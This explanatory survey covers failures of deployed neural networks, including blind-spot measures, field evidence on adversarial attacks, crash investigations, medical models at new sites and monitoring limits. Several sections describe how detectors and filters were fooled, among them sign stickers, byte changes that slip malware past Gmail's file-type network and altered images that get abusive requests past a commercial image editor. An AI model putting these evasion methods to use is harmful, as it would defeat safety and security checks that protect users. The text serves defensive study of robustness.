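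They also removed weights and reset whole layers. This hurt the infrared networks less than the stained-image networks, which suggests that the infrared networks had unused capacity and so were not too small for the task. These results do not show that spare capacity caused the failure, because the stained-image networks had the same design and learned to use shape and texture.

An auditor who saw only the infrared network would probably have accepted 76 per cent accuracy as the best possible on a difficult task. The stained images of the same tissue revealed the problem, but few audits have such a direct comparison.

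### Blind-spot mass

Auditors can also ask how much of real use falls in conditions that their data barely cover. Good-Turing estimation, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates the share of future cases with conditions that are missing from the data. Suppose a hospital has logged 10,000 cases, and 300 of them each show a condition that appears in no other logged case. Then about 3 per cent of future cases will show a condition that is not in the log.

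A case drawn at random from the log of 10,000 can stand in for the next patient. Its condition is missing from the other 9,999 cases only if it is one of the 300 conditions that appear once in the log, and the chance of that is 3 per cent. In general, the estimated chance that the next case has a condition not in the log is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of conditions seen exactly once and n is the number of cases. The estimate assumes that future cases come from the same source as the logged ones.

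Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend this to conditions that the data contain but only rarely:

B(τ) = sum of P(x) over all conditions x with N(x) < τ

P(x) is the share of real use that falls under condition x, N(x) is the number of examples of x in the data, and τ is the smallest number of examples the auditor considers enough. B(1) is the share of real use under conditions with no examples in the data, which Good-Turing estimation measures.

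Pal and colleagues applied the measure to wristband sensors that recognise activities such as walking, climbing stairs and falling. When they divided the activities finely by type, sensor angle and intensity of movement, B(5) was 94.9 per cent. They then grouped 275 hospital admissions from MIMIC-IV, a public medical database, by the first four digits of the main diagnosis code, and B(5) was again 94.9 per cent. They conclude that such poor coverage is a general property of deployed machine learning.

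The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Despite its subtitle, the paper does not use Good-Turing estimation in its results. Pal and colleagues estimated P(x) by each condition's share of the data, so a condition that never appears gets a probability of zero, and B(1) is always zero. The hospital figure therefore means only that about 261 of the 275 admissions had a diagnosis code shared by fewer than five patients in the sample. The remaining 14 admissions could cover at most two codes. With so few admissions and so many possible diagnoses, almost any hospital would give a similar figure.

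The result also depends heavily on how the auditor divides the conditions. Pal and colleagues showed this with 1,533 five-second recordings from two people in a public activity dataset:

| Conditions defined by | Number of conditions | Average recordings per condition |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | 14 | 110 |
| Activity and sensor tilt | 44 | 35 |
| Activity, tilt and intensity | 78 | 20 |

Blind-spot mass rose each time the same data were divided into finer conditions. If every recording has its own condition, B(5) reaches 100 per cent. The match between the wristband and hospital figures is therefore not very informative, because the researchers chose how finely to divide both datasets. The measure is more useful for comparing datasets under one fixed division, or for showing which conditions need more examples.

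A poorly covered condition is also not necessarily a blind spot, since networks can often handle combinations they have rarely seen. Pal and colleagues split overall accuracy into two parts:

accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy in well-covered conditions + B × accuracy in the rest

Suppose B, the share of cases from conditions the data barely cover, is 30 per cent, and an audit finds 99 per cent accuracy in the well-covered conditions. Overall accuracy could be anywhere from 69.3 to 99.3 per cent, because the audit puts no limit on the error elsewhere. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that audit tools can give developers a "false sense of security" for this reason. Even within one condition, 60 random tests without a mistake are still compatible with an error rate of nearly 5 per cent. To narrow the range for overall accuracy, the auditor has to collect and test cases from the poorly covered conditions.

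## Deliberate attacks on deployed systems

Once a network is in use, people who would profit from its mistakes start looking for failures that an audit missed. Spammers want to get their pictures past image filters, and phishers want to get fake login pages that steal passwords past page detectors. Researchers also attack products to find out which attacks can work, but only evidence of real abuse shows whether criminals use them.

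### Stickers on traffic signs

Between 2017 and 2024, researchers published six attacks in which printed stickers or posters made a detector miss a real traffic sign or see a false one. They mostly used research models, whose parameters are public. One of the attacks, a 2018 sticker attack called RP2, hid signs 63.5 per cent of the time from the model it was designed for and 18.9 per cent of the time from a different model. The researchers tested only two of the six attacks on a commercial car, each on a single car model.

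Wang, Xie and colleagues ran the first large test of physical-world attacks on commercial cars' traffic sign recognition in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from best-selling brands in the United States. Two recognise stop signs and three recognise speed-limit signs, with one recognising both.

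The researchers recreated three attacks that hide signs and designed stickers against two public models. This gave 30 combinations of attack, public model, car and sign. They drove past each altered sign three times and counted an attack as successful if the car failed to show the driver the sign when the driver needed it.

| Attack | Reported success on the model it was designed for | Reported success on other models | Successful combinations on the four cars |
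|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | 63.5% | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB (2019) | 60.5% | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE (2022) | 98.8% | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the third column. Two attacks succeeded, both against the same car's stop-sign detector and in all three runs. That car recognised every altered speed-limit sign. The attack with the best published record failed on all four cars, although its developers had reported success against a commercial car.

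Wang and colleagues think part of the explanation is a design they call spatial memorization. They showed a sign to each of four parked cars for one second, hid it for a minute and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four still responded as if the sign were there. A car with this memory needs to recognise the sign only once on its approach, so an attacker has to hide it at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are ten such moments and a sticker has an independent 90 per cent chance of hiding the sign at each, the chance that it works every time is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. When Wang and colleagues took this memory into account, the success rates of some published attacks fell from 50–90 per cent to 6.6 per cent or less, even for an attacker who knew the model completely.

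Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it recognised the stop sign in all six attacks, and the car that the stickers fooled has it. The cars' networks may differ too much from the public models.

Memory also makes the opposite attack, making a car see a sign that isn't there, easier. If a poster has a 10 per cent chance of producing a false sign at each of ten moments, the chance that the car sees and remembers at least one is 65 per cent. Wang and colleagues did not test false signs on the cars, so their low success rate applies only to hiding real ones. They also drove at 5 miles per hour on a sunny, empty rooftop. They did not adapt the stickers to any particular car, so an attacker with time to experiment on one car model might do better.

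### Malware in Gmail and altered images

The design of the whole system may have protected some of the cars, but in Gmail one weak component exposed the rest of the system. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) studied how Gmail checks attachments for malware. Thorough scanning is slow and uses a lot of computing power, so a neural network called Magika first identifies the file type and helps route the file to a specialised scanner. If Magika misidentifies a malicious document, the wrong scanner may examine it and miss the malware.

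Nasr and colleagues, who worked at Google and Google DeepMind, could fool Magika in 90 per cent of cases by changing 13 bytes of a file. Google had published the network with the same parameters that Gmail used, so the researchers did not need an attack that would transfer from a different model. The 90 per cent is the share of files that Magika misidentified, not the share of malware that reached an inbox. The researchers also got some samples past the entire system, with Gmail's permission, and sent malware only to themselves.

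Magika's developers had warned that they had not designed it to resist attacks. Gmail adopted it because it identified many important file types more accurately than older tools. Magika is therefore another example of a network that was accurate on ordinary inputs but not robust to attack. Nasr and colleagues then developed a defence, which Google has deployed. Even a well-resourced attacker who could change 50 bytes succeeded against the defended network only 20 per cent of the time.

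Commercial models that process both images and text have also failed such tests. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that altered pictures led some of these models to identify a public figure as someone else. In another test, a commercial image editor rejected a whole set of abusive requests about AI-generated pictures of women, but accepted 81 per cent of them after the researchers altered the pictures. Transferred attacks can therefore work well on current products, even though most of the stickers failed on cars.

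### Disguised images in illicit advertising

Criminals have been getting past image filters for years, but with much cruder methods. In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) studied pornographic pictures that advertisers had disguised and posted on two Chinese platforms, Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo. The pictures carried contact details or codes for illicit products, so they had to remain understandable to customers. The researchers built a program that searched for these details and then examined each person in a picture separately, because advertisers rarely disguise every part equally.

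The program flagged 4,353 of 4,042,698 pictures as disguised pornography, or about one in 930. Four widely used detectors, including Google's and Baidu's, all missed 35.6 per cent of the flagged pictures. The program counted a picture only if at least one of these detectors had already missed it, so this figure is not their miss rate for all pornography.

Most of the disguises were easy to see. Yuan and colleagues found added visual noise in 2,130 pictures, areas that had been covered up in 1,517, and rotation in 1,083. Many pictures combined several techniques. One campaign posted 1,325 pictures in three months, 1,238 of which were versions of the same image.

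The researchers also looked for pictures that had passed all four detectors and contained almost invisible changes, and found none. To check that their program could detect such changes, they made 200 altered pictures with a standard gradient-based attack, and it flagged 196. This is good but not conclusive evidence that advertisers on these platforms were not using optimised attacks in 2018. The search covered only pictures that had passed all four detectors, so it could have missed pictures optimised against just one.

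*Seeing the Unseen* (2026) describes an ongoing arms race in which illicit advertisers move between platforms and types of media.

### Phishing pages that confused a detector

For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), researchers from universities and industry looked for attackers who use gradients. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples. They then asked a security company for data from its deep learning phishing detector.

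Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, describe how a detector of this kind compares a web page's appearance with that of well-known brands' real pages. If a page closely resembles a brand's page but is not genuine, the detector treats it as phishing. If the resemblance is weak, the detector lets the page through, and if it is in between, the page goes to a human analyst.

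In July 2022 alone, the company's detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 samples. Apruzzese and colleagues found that the vast majority were out of distribution, so most of these failures came from unfamiliar pages rather than tiny changes to familiar ones. They found decades-old tricks in a small subset of the rest.

But this sample could easily have missed the most successful attacks. The detector sends a page to an analyst only when its confidence is in the middle range. If an attacker had used gradients to push the confidence below that range, the detector would have let the page through, and the page would not be among the 9,000.

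A larger study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024), avoids part of this problem by starting from more than 450,000 known real-world phishing sites. It included a manual analysis of 6,000 that detectors had missed. It also found simple tricks, such as leaving out the brand's logo.

A phishing page has to fool a person as well as the detector. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people real phishing pages that had got past the detector's automatic block, without telling them the study was about phishing. Most participants recognised the badly made pages as suspicious, but some of the better ones fooled nearly everyone, including people with IT expertise. Crude changes can therefore be enough to fool both the detector and people.

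### Why cheap tricks usually suffice

Researchers usually set themselves a harder task than criminals face, because they allow only changes that people can hardly see. A spammer can alter a picture as much as customers will tolerate, and can try another if the first fails. If each disguised picture has a 20 per cent chance of passing a filter and the outcomes are independent, a spammer who posts ten versions has an 89 per cent chance of getting at least one through.

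Gradient attacks also require the model itself, a similar model or many test queries, which outsiders rarely have. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers, where the first ones block mass attempts and deep learning operates mainly in the last. The system also delays its response, so a spammer can't easily tell which change affected the result. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about network intrusion detection systems, which outsiders normally cannot query.

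Attacks that look realistic on paper can also assume that attackers know more than they likely would. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, examined a published attack in which a doctor or nurse hides improper access to patient records from a detection model. To know 30 per cent of one week's access log, an attacker would need about 24,700 entries, but a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of only 140. IT staff might have the full log, but Eykholt and colleagues point out that they could bypass the detector.

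Expertise in the crime can be more useful to an attacker than expertise in machine learning. In a 2021 competition, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so a criminal who cares more about time than the number of queries might prefer the third-placed team's approach.

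Research papers seldom cover such costs. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none measured the cost of people's work.

### Surveys and incident records

Surveys of people who build or run these systems could reveal attacks that never became public. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reports interviews with 28 organisations, most of which lacked the tools to prevent, detect or respond to attacks on their models. Their lack of reported incidents is therefore hard to interpret, because attacks may have gone undetected.

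*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) reports a survey of practitioners, some of whom had encountered evasion, in which an attacker alters an input, or poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. These incidents were less common than ordinary security problems. The paper also cites 15 earlier interviews that turned up only rudimentary attacks, and a study of 83 participants whose awareness of machine-learning security was generally low.

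All these samples are small compared with the number of organisations that use machine learning, and the answers depend on what people noticed, remembered and were willing to disclose. People interested in security may also be more likely to take part. An "evasion" in such a survey could be anything from a rotated picture to an optimised attack, so even a reliable count would not show how often criminals use gradient-based attacks.

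Incident catalogues have the opposite problem, because they can include attacks that no criminal carried out. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases, mainly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In some cases, academics attacked a real product without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to.

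### Rare attacks or unnoticed ones

The field evidence suggests that optimised adversarial examples were mainly a laboratory concern until at least 2022. Yuan and colleagues searched millions of images for near-invisible changes and found none, while visible tricks were common and effective. The phishing evidence supports the same conclusion, but it is weaker because of how the company's detector selected the samples. In 2026, *A No-Defense Defense* repeated that there was no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradients, but it cited earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues rather than a new search.

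Attacks may also be under-reported, because a successful one can look like an ordinary mistake by the model and companies have little reason to publicise either. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude only that they cannot yet prove that real attackers compute gradients. However, under-reporting alone is a poor explanation for the results on illicit advertising, because those researchers collected the images themselves rather than relying on victims' reports.

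The case that criminals will use optimised attacks more often is stronger, because they prefer simple tricks only while those tricks work. The Gmail study describes a case where an optimised attack may be easier. Disguising malware from a specialised scanner is normally laborious, but misleading the network in front of it took only a few changed bytes. The attack was easy partly because Google had published the exact network it used. More companies may face this risk if they build products on public models, although publication also allowed researchers to find the weakness and help fix it.

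Better filters that block crude disguises could push criminals toward the kinds of attacks that have succeeded in tests on Gmail and commercial image models. This is still a prediction, and those tests do not show that anyone has used such attacks for gain.

### Model size in the field

None of these field studies relates an attack's success to model size. The car makers keep their networks secret, so Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the car they fooled had a larger or smaller network than the others. In the study of disguised advertising, a freely available detector from Yahoo caught 39.7 per cent of the flagged pictures, more than any of the three commercial services. But the commercial models' sizes were unknown, and the four detectors probably differed in training data and in how readily they flagged a picture.

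A larger detector might catch more of the phishing pages, since most of them were unlike the training data, and Miller and colleagues found that larger networks often do better on shifted data. To find out, a security company would have to run detectors of several sizes on the same stream of real pages.

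## Unprovoked failures of deployed systems

Deployed networks also fail when nobody is trying to fool them. The most useful evidence comes from crash investigations and from studies of how a model performs at new hospitals, because both can sometimes trace a failure to particular inputs. But a driving system contains much more than a network, and a crash can have several causes at once. Only perception errors, in which the software misreads what its sensors recorded, are clearly blind spots of a network. The sensors may also record too little, the software may read the scene correctly but respond badly (a planning error), or a person who should have stepped in may not.

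### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), uses the car's own data to reconstruct what the software did.

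The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
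| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its class, such as a bicycle following its lane. Whenever the object's class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. If an object is 6 metres to the left of the car's lane and 4.5 metres away a second later, it should reach the lane in another three seconds, but that estimate requires both positions. The software couldn't calculate speed from a single position, so it usually treated a newly reclassified object as stationary.

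Uber's software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to stop the car within its programmed braking limits. The car could decelerate at no more than 7 metres per second squared, and its deceleration could increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. Stopping from 44 miles per hour under these limits takes about 41 metres, which the car covers in 2.1 seconds at that speed. The software then delayed braking for one second, because Uber had added a delay out of concern about false alarms. It did not alert the human operator until 0.2 seconds before impact.

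The changing labels were a perception error, but the system's designers chose to discard the earlier positions and to make no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk. The system reported no sensor faults during the trip. The operator had been looking at her phone, and NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber had also switched off the car maker's collision warning and emergency braking.

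This account of what the software did is reliable because it comes from logged data. It is less informative about the classifier, because the log records the labels but not why the classifier produced them. Steady labels would not necessarily have prevented the crash. When the software kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" for more than a moment, it predicted that the woman would move along the next lane instead of crossing the road. After the crash, Uber made two changes that don't depend on the size of the network. The revised software keeps an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and it brakes as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a collision.

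### Glare, dust and late warnings

A driving system can also fail because its cameras have a poor view of the road. In mid-2021, Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. Its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), still needs human supervision, so Tesla added software meant to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. In effect, this software detects one kind of out-of-distribution input.

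The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has examined nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system was operating in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

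The regulator, NHTSA, opened the case in October 2024 and upgraded it in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation. It estimates that the case now covers 3,203,754 vehicles, and it is examining six more incidents that may be related. NHTSA asked Tesla for more data on 2 July 2026 in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as still active after a crash in October. NHTSA says the available data "raise concerns", but it has not concluded that the cars have a defect.

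The link between poor visibility and these crashes is therefore plausible and officially documented, but not settled. Tesla's own analysis suggests that an updated version of the warning software might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. It is also unclear how many of the errors the network caused. If glare turns every pixel showing a car white, no network can detect the car from that image alone, but a better-trained network might detect a car that is still faintly visible. The regulator has asked Tesla how far away the system can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare, which could help to distinguish between these two causes.

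Outsiders can check little of this. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's public page were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more deaths in the regulator's filings, but redactions limit what the public can learn from those filings. A report that the system was engaged does not show that it misperceived the road, so these crashes are not yet evidence of a blind spot.

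### Emergency vehicles and school buses

Crashes into parked emergency vehicles look like the result of a typical blind spot, since drivers seldom meet a police car stopped across a motorway lane. In August 2021, NHTSA began investigating such crashes by Teslas using Autopilot, an older driver-assistance system. The investigation initially covered 11 crashes at scenes marked by warning lights, flares or cones.

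Tesla then recalled 2,031,220 vehicles in December 2023 because Autopilot's controls did too little to prevent misuse, Digital Trends reports. The recall update made alerts more prominent and added checks on the driver. Because the recall concerned driver supervision, it leaves open whether the network failed to recognise the parked vehicles. The regulator later found crashes in cars that already had the update, and in April 2024 it opened a review of whether the remedy was adequate. The Digital Trends timeline gives no outcome for that review.

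On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of a California freeway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he was asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, so the crash is not yet evidence of a perception error.

Tesla's manual says that its camera-based driver monitoring does not activate in poor light, or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. Low sun could therefore weaken two safeguards at once, by dazzling the road cameras and giving the driver a reason to wear sunglasses. If each safeguard failed independently in one of every 100 drives, both would fail in one of every 10,000, but if the same conditions caused both failures, both could fail in almost one of every 100. Multiplying the separate failure rates would then understate the risk, though no investigation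 has shown that the same conditions caused both safeguards to fail in a particular crash.

Waymo's handling of school buses is a clearer example of a possible planning error. In October 2025, NHTSA opened a case after a driverless Waymo taxi in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. The taxi had stopped first, which suggests that it detected the bus but chose the wrong action, though it may instead have misread the bus's signals. Waymo recalled the software on about 3,000 vehicles that December.

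### Medical models at new sites

Hospitals provide better evidence about perception, because researchers can run the same model on labelled images from several places. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on X-rays from two US hospital systems in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018). Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from those two systems but 0.815 on images from a third.

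The researchers also found a likely reason for the loss of accuracy. About 34 per cent of the X-rays from one training hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent from the other. Networks could identify which hospital an image came from more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and a rule that used only the hospital would have reached an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data. The hospital was therefore a strong but spurious feature, useless at a third site. The loss of accuracy is fairly well established, but the evidence of how much the network relied on this shortcut is only circumstantial.

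Much simpler models can fail at new sites too. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used sepsis warning system in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. The developer had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63 at their own hospital, where the system missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. The developer and the researchers defined sepsis differently, which may explain part of the gap in AUC. Excess network capacity cannot explain the failure, because the system was a penalised logistic regression, a type of linear classifier.

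A medical system's performance can depend as much on the clinic's equipment and rooms as on its patients. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that checks photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. In Thai clinics, it rejected 21 per cent of 1,838 photographs as too poor to assess. Some nurses had taken the pictures in rooms they could not darken properly. The system did not guess when it rejected a photograph, but some patients then had to travel to a specialist even when a nurse could see no problem.

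Later prospective results were better. In a prospective study, researchers decide what to measure before the patients arrive, so they cannot choose only the favourable cases afterwards. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme. The system detected 91.4 per cent of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8 per cent for the specialists who reviewed the images.

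A larger and more recent test is Sweden's MASAI trial of breast screening, in which a model sorted mammograms by risk and radiologists used the result to decide how many of them should read each one. Gommers and colleagues (2026) counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds and include tumours that screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the model's help and 1.76 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The screening process as a whole did no worse with the model by this measure, but the model may still have blind spots, because radiologists also read the images and may have corrected its errors.

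### Rare animals at unfamiliar cameras

Wildlife cameras show how a change of place can damage performance on rare cases more than overall accuracy suggests. Each camera photographs the same patch of ground for months, so a network can learn its background as well as its animals. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) measured the effect in *WILDS*, a collection of datasets for testing models under natural shifts:

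| Measure | Cameras used in training | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.7% | 71.6% |
| Average score across species (macro F1) | 47.0 | 31.0 |

Accuracy counts every photograph equally, so it mostly reflects performance on common animals and empty frames. Macro F1 combines missed animals and false sightings into a score for each species, then weights every species equally. Macro F1 fell by a third, while accuracy fell by only 4 percentage points. A conservation group that monitored only accuracy could miss most of the decline, even though it may have installed the cameras to find rare species.

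These records come from real cameras, but the researchers tested the networks afterwards. The tests show what can happen at a new site, but they don't measure the harm to any particular conservation project.

### The missing denominator

Incident records list failures but usually not how many times the system could have failed. Nine crashes in glare or dust would be much more alarming if FSD had met such conditions a thousand times than if it had met them a hundred million times.

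Testing can limit the failure rate, though less tightly than many people expect. If each input has a probability p of causing a failure, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a network passes n tests without a failure, the highest failure rate compatible with that result at 95 per cent confidence is the rate at which the chance of passing all n tests is 0.05. For large n, this rate is close to 3/n. A network that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could therefore still fail about 3 times in 10,000, or about 300 times a day if it makes a million decisions a day.

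The calculation is valid only for independent tests, but consecutive video frames are nearly identical. If 10,000 frames come from 100 drives, they may provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests, which would raise the limit to about 3 per cent.

Even this guarantee no longer holds if conditions change. Suppose a clinic's network passes the 10,000 tests, and the clinic then buys a new camera that supplies 1 per cent of its images. If the network fails on half of those images, it will make 5,000 errors in every million decisions. The original tests could not have revealed this, because none of them used the new camera.

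How much safer Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) appears depends on the baseline. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) gives Tesla's own figures for major collisions, meaning those in which an airbag deploys. Cars with FSD engaged travelled 5.1 to 5.7 million miles per major collision, at least seven times Tesla's estimate of 699,000 miles for the average US driver. But Teslas driven by hand with active safety features travelled about 2.1 million miles per major collision, and the FSD figure is 2.4 to 2.7 times that.

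Even the second comparison does not measure the network's performance alone. Drivers may use FSD more on easier roads, and they can take over before it crashes. A mile without a collision may therefore include a serious perception error that a person corrected. An overall crash rate also cannot reveal a blind spot in rare conditions. If FSD were ten times as likely to crash in glare, but only one mile in 1,000 had glare, its overall crash rate would rise by less than 1 per cent.

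In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for the total monthly mileage in each driving mode. These figures would provide part of the data needed to calculate a crash rate, but not the number of miles driven in poor visibility. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

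### What monitoring catches

Monitoring accuracy requires knowing the correct answers, which often arrive late or never. A hospital may learn months later that a scan showed cancer, and a wildlife group may check only a small sample of its photographs. Even when the answers arrive promptly, an average can hide a change at one site. Suppose a company serves 50 clinics of equal size, and a new scanner raises one clinic's error rate from 5 to 15 per cent. The overall rate rises only from 5 to 5.2 per cent. If the company checks 1,000 cases a month, the measured rate typically varies by about 0.7 percentage points by chance, so the company would not notice the rise.

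Tracking each clinic separately makes the change easier to see, but not immediately, because the company would have only about 20 checked cases a month from the affected clinic, with three errors expected instead of one. Gradual drift is even harder to see. A decline that takes a year may barely show from one month to the next, so it helps to compare new results with a fixed early period.

Some monitors need no labels because they compare new inputs with old ones. They can detect a different scanner or a change in image preparation, including the decoding and colour mismatches described earlier, but they can't show whether the change causes errors. Pal and colleagues add that such a test may correctly find no shift while rare, poorly covered conditions still account for most of the failures. Those conditions were part of the original data source, so there is no change to detect.

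An out-of-distribution detector examines each input separately, and when unfamiliar inputs are rare, most of its alarms can be false. Suppose 1,000 inputs in a million are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of the ordinary ones. It will raise 950 correct alarms and 49,950 false ones, so about one alarm in 54 will be correct. A hospital might send all the flagged cases to a doctor, but a car cannot brake hard for every false alarm. Uber's one-second delay in Tempe shows that trying to avoid false alarms can make a real emergency worse.

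Tesla's visibility monitor provides rare, unfavourable field evidence about a detector of this kind. However, the regulator selected these nine cases because the cars had crashed, so they exclude any occasions when the monitor warned drivers in time, however many there were. The cases show that the detector can miss common conditions, but not how often it does.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) attempted a broader count of failures that escape monitoring. Of 36 public incidents, 53 per cent were "silent", meaning that people discovered them only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. This figure is weak evidence about neural networks because the work has a single author, focuses on language models and counts the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software as an AI system. Public incidents are also a biased sample, because a failure that a monitor catches early may never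 become public.

The same work cites a more specific example from research on AI agents. Measured accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five periods, while the variety of the system's outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. A dashboard showing only accuracy would not have shown this drop.

### Capacity, data or design

These records seldom show whether a network's capacity, its training data or the design of the surrounding system caused a failure. Neither the Tempe report nor the regulator's published account of the visibility crashes describes testing the same inputs on networks of different sizes.

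Where the evidence points to a cause, it is usually something other than model capacity. The Tempe software discarded information that it already had. The pneumonia network was trained on data from hospitals with very different rates of disease, and the sepsis model was not a deep network. But none of these cases rules out a contribution from capacity. A smaller pneumonia network might have relied less on identifying the hospital, or it might have relied on this more because the hospital was easier to recognise than the disease.

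It is just as hard to tell from the outside whether training software caused a failure. Bajaj describes a one-line error in a Hugging Face library for training language models. The library used an average over a whole sequence instead of a separate value for each token, so it calculated the wrong gradients. The loss still fell normally, and the error went unnoticed until a contributor compared the code with a published specification. The example shows that a library fault can escape the usual checks during training, but not that this fault caused any failure in use.

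Future driving records may be no easier to interpret. According to Teslarati, the next major version of FSD will have a much larger network and a closer connection between prediction and control. If that version crashes less often, crash totals alone will not show whether the change came from the larger network, the new design, additional training data or different driving conditions.
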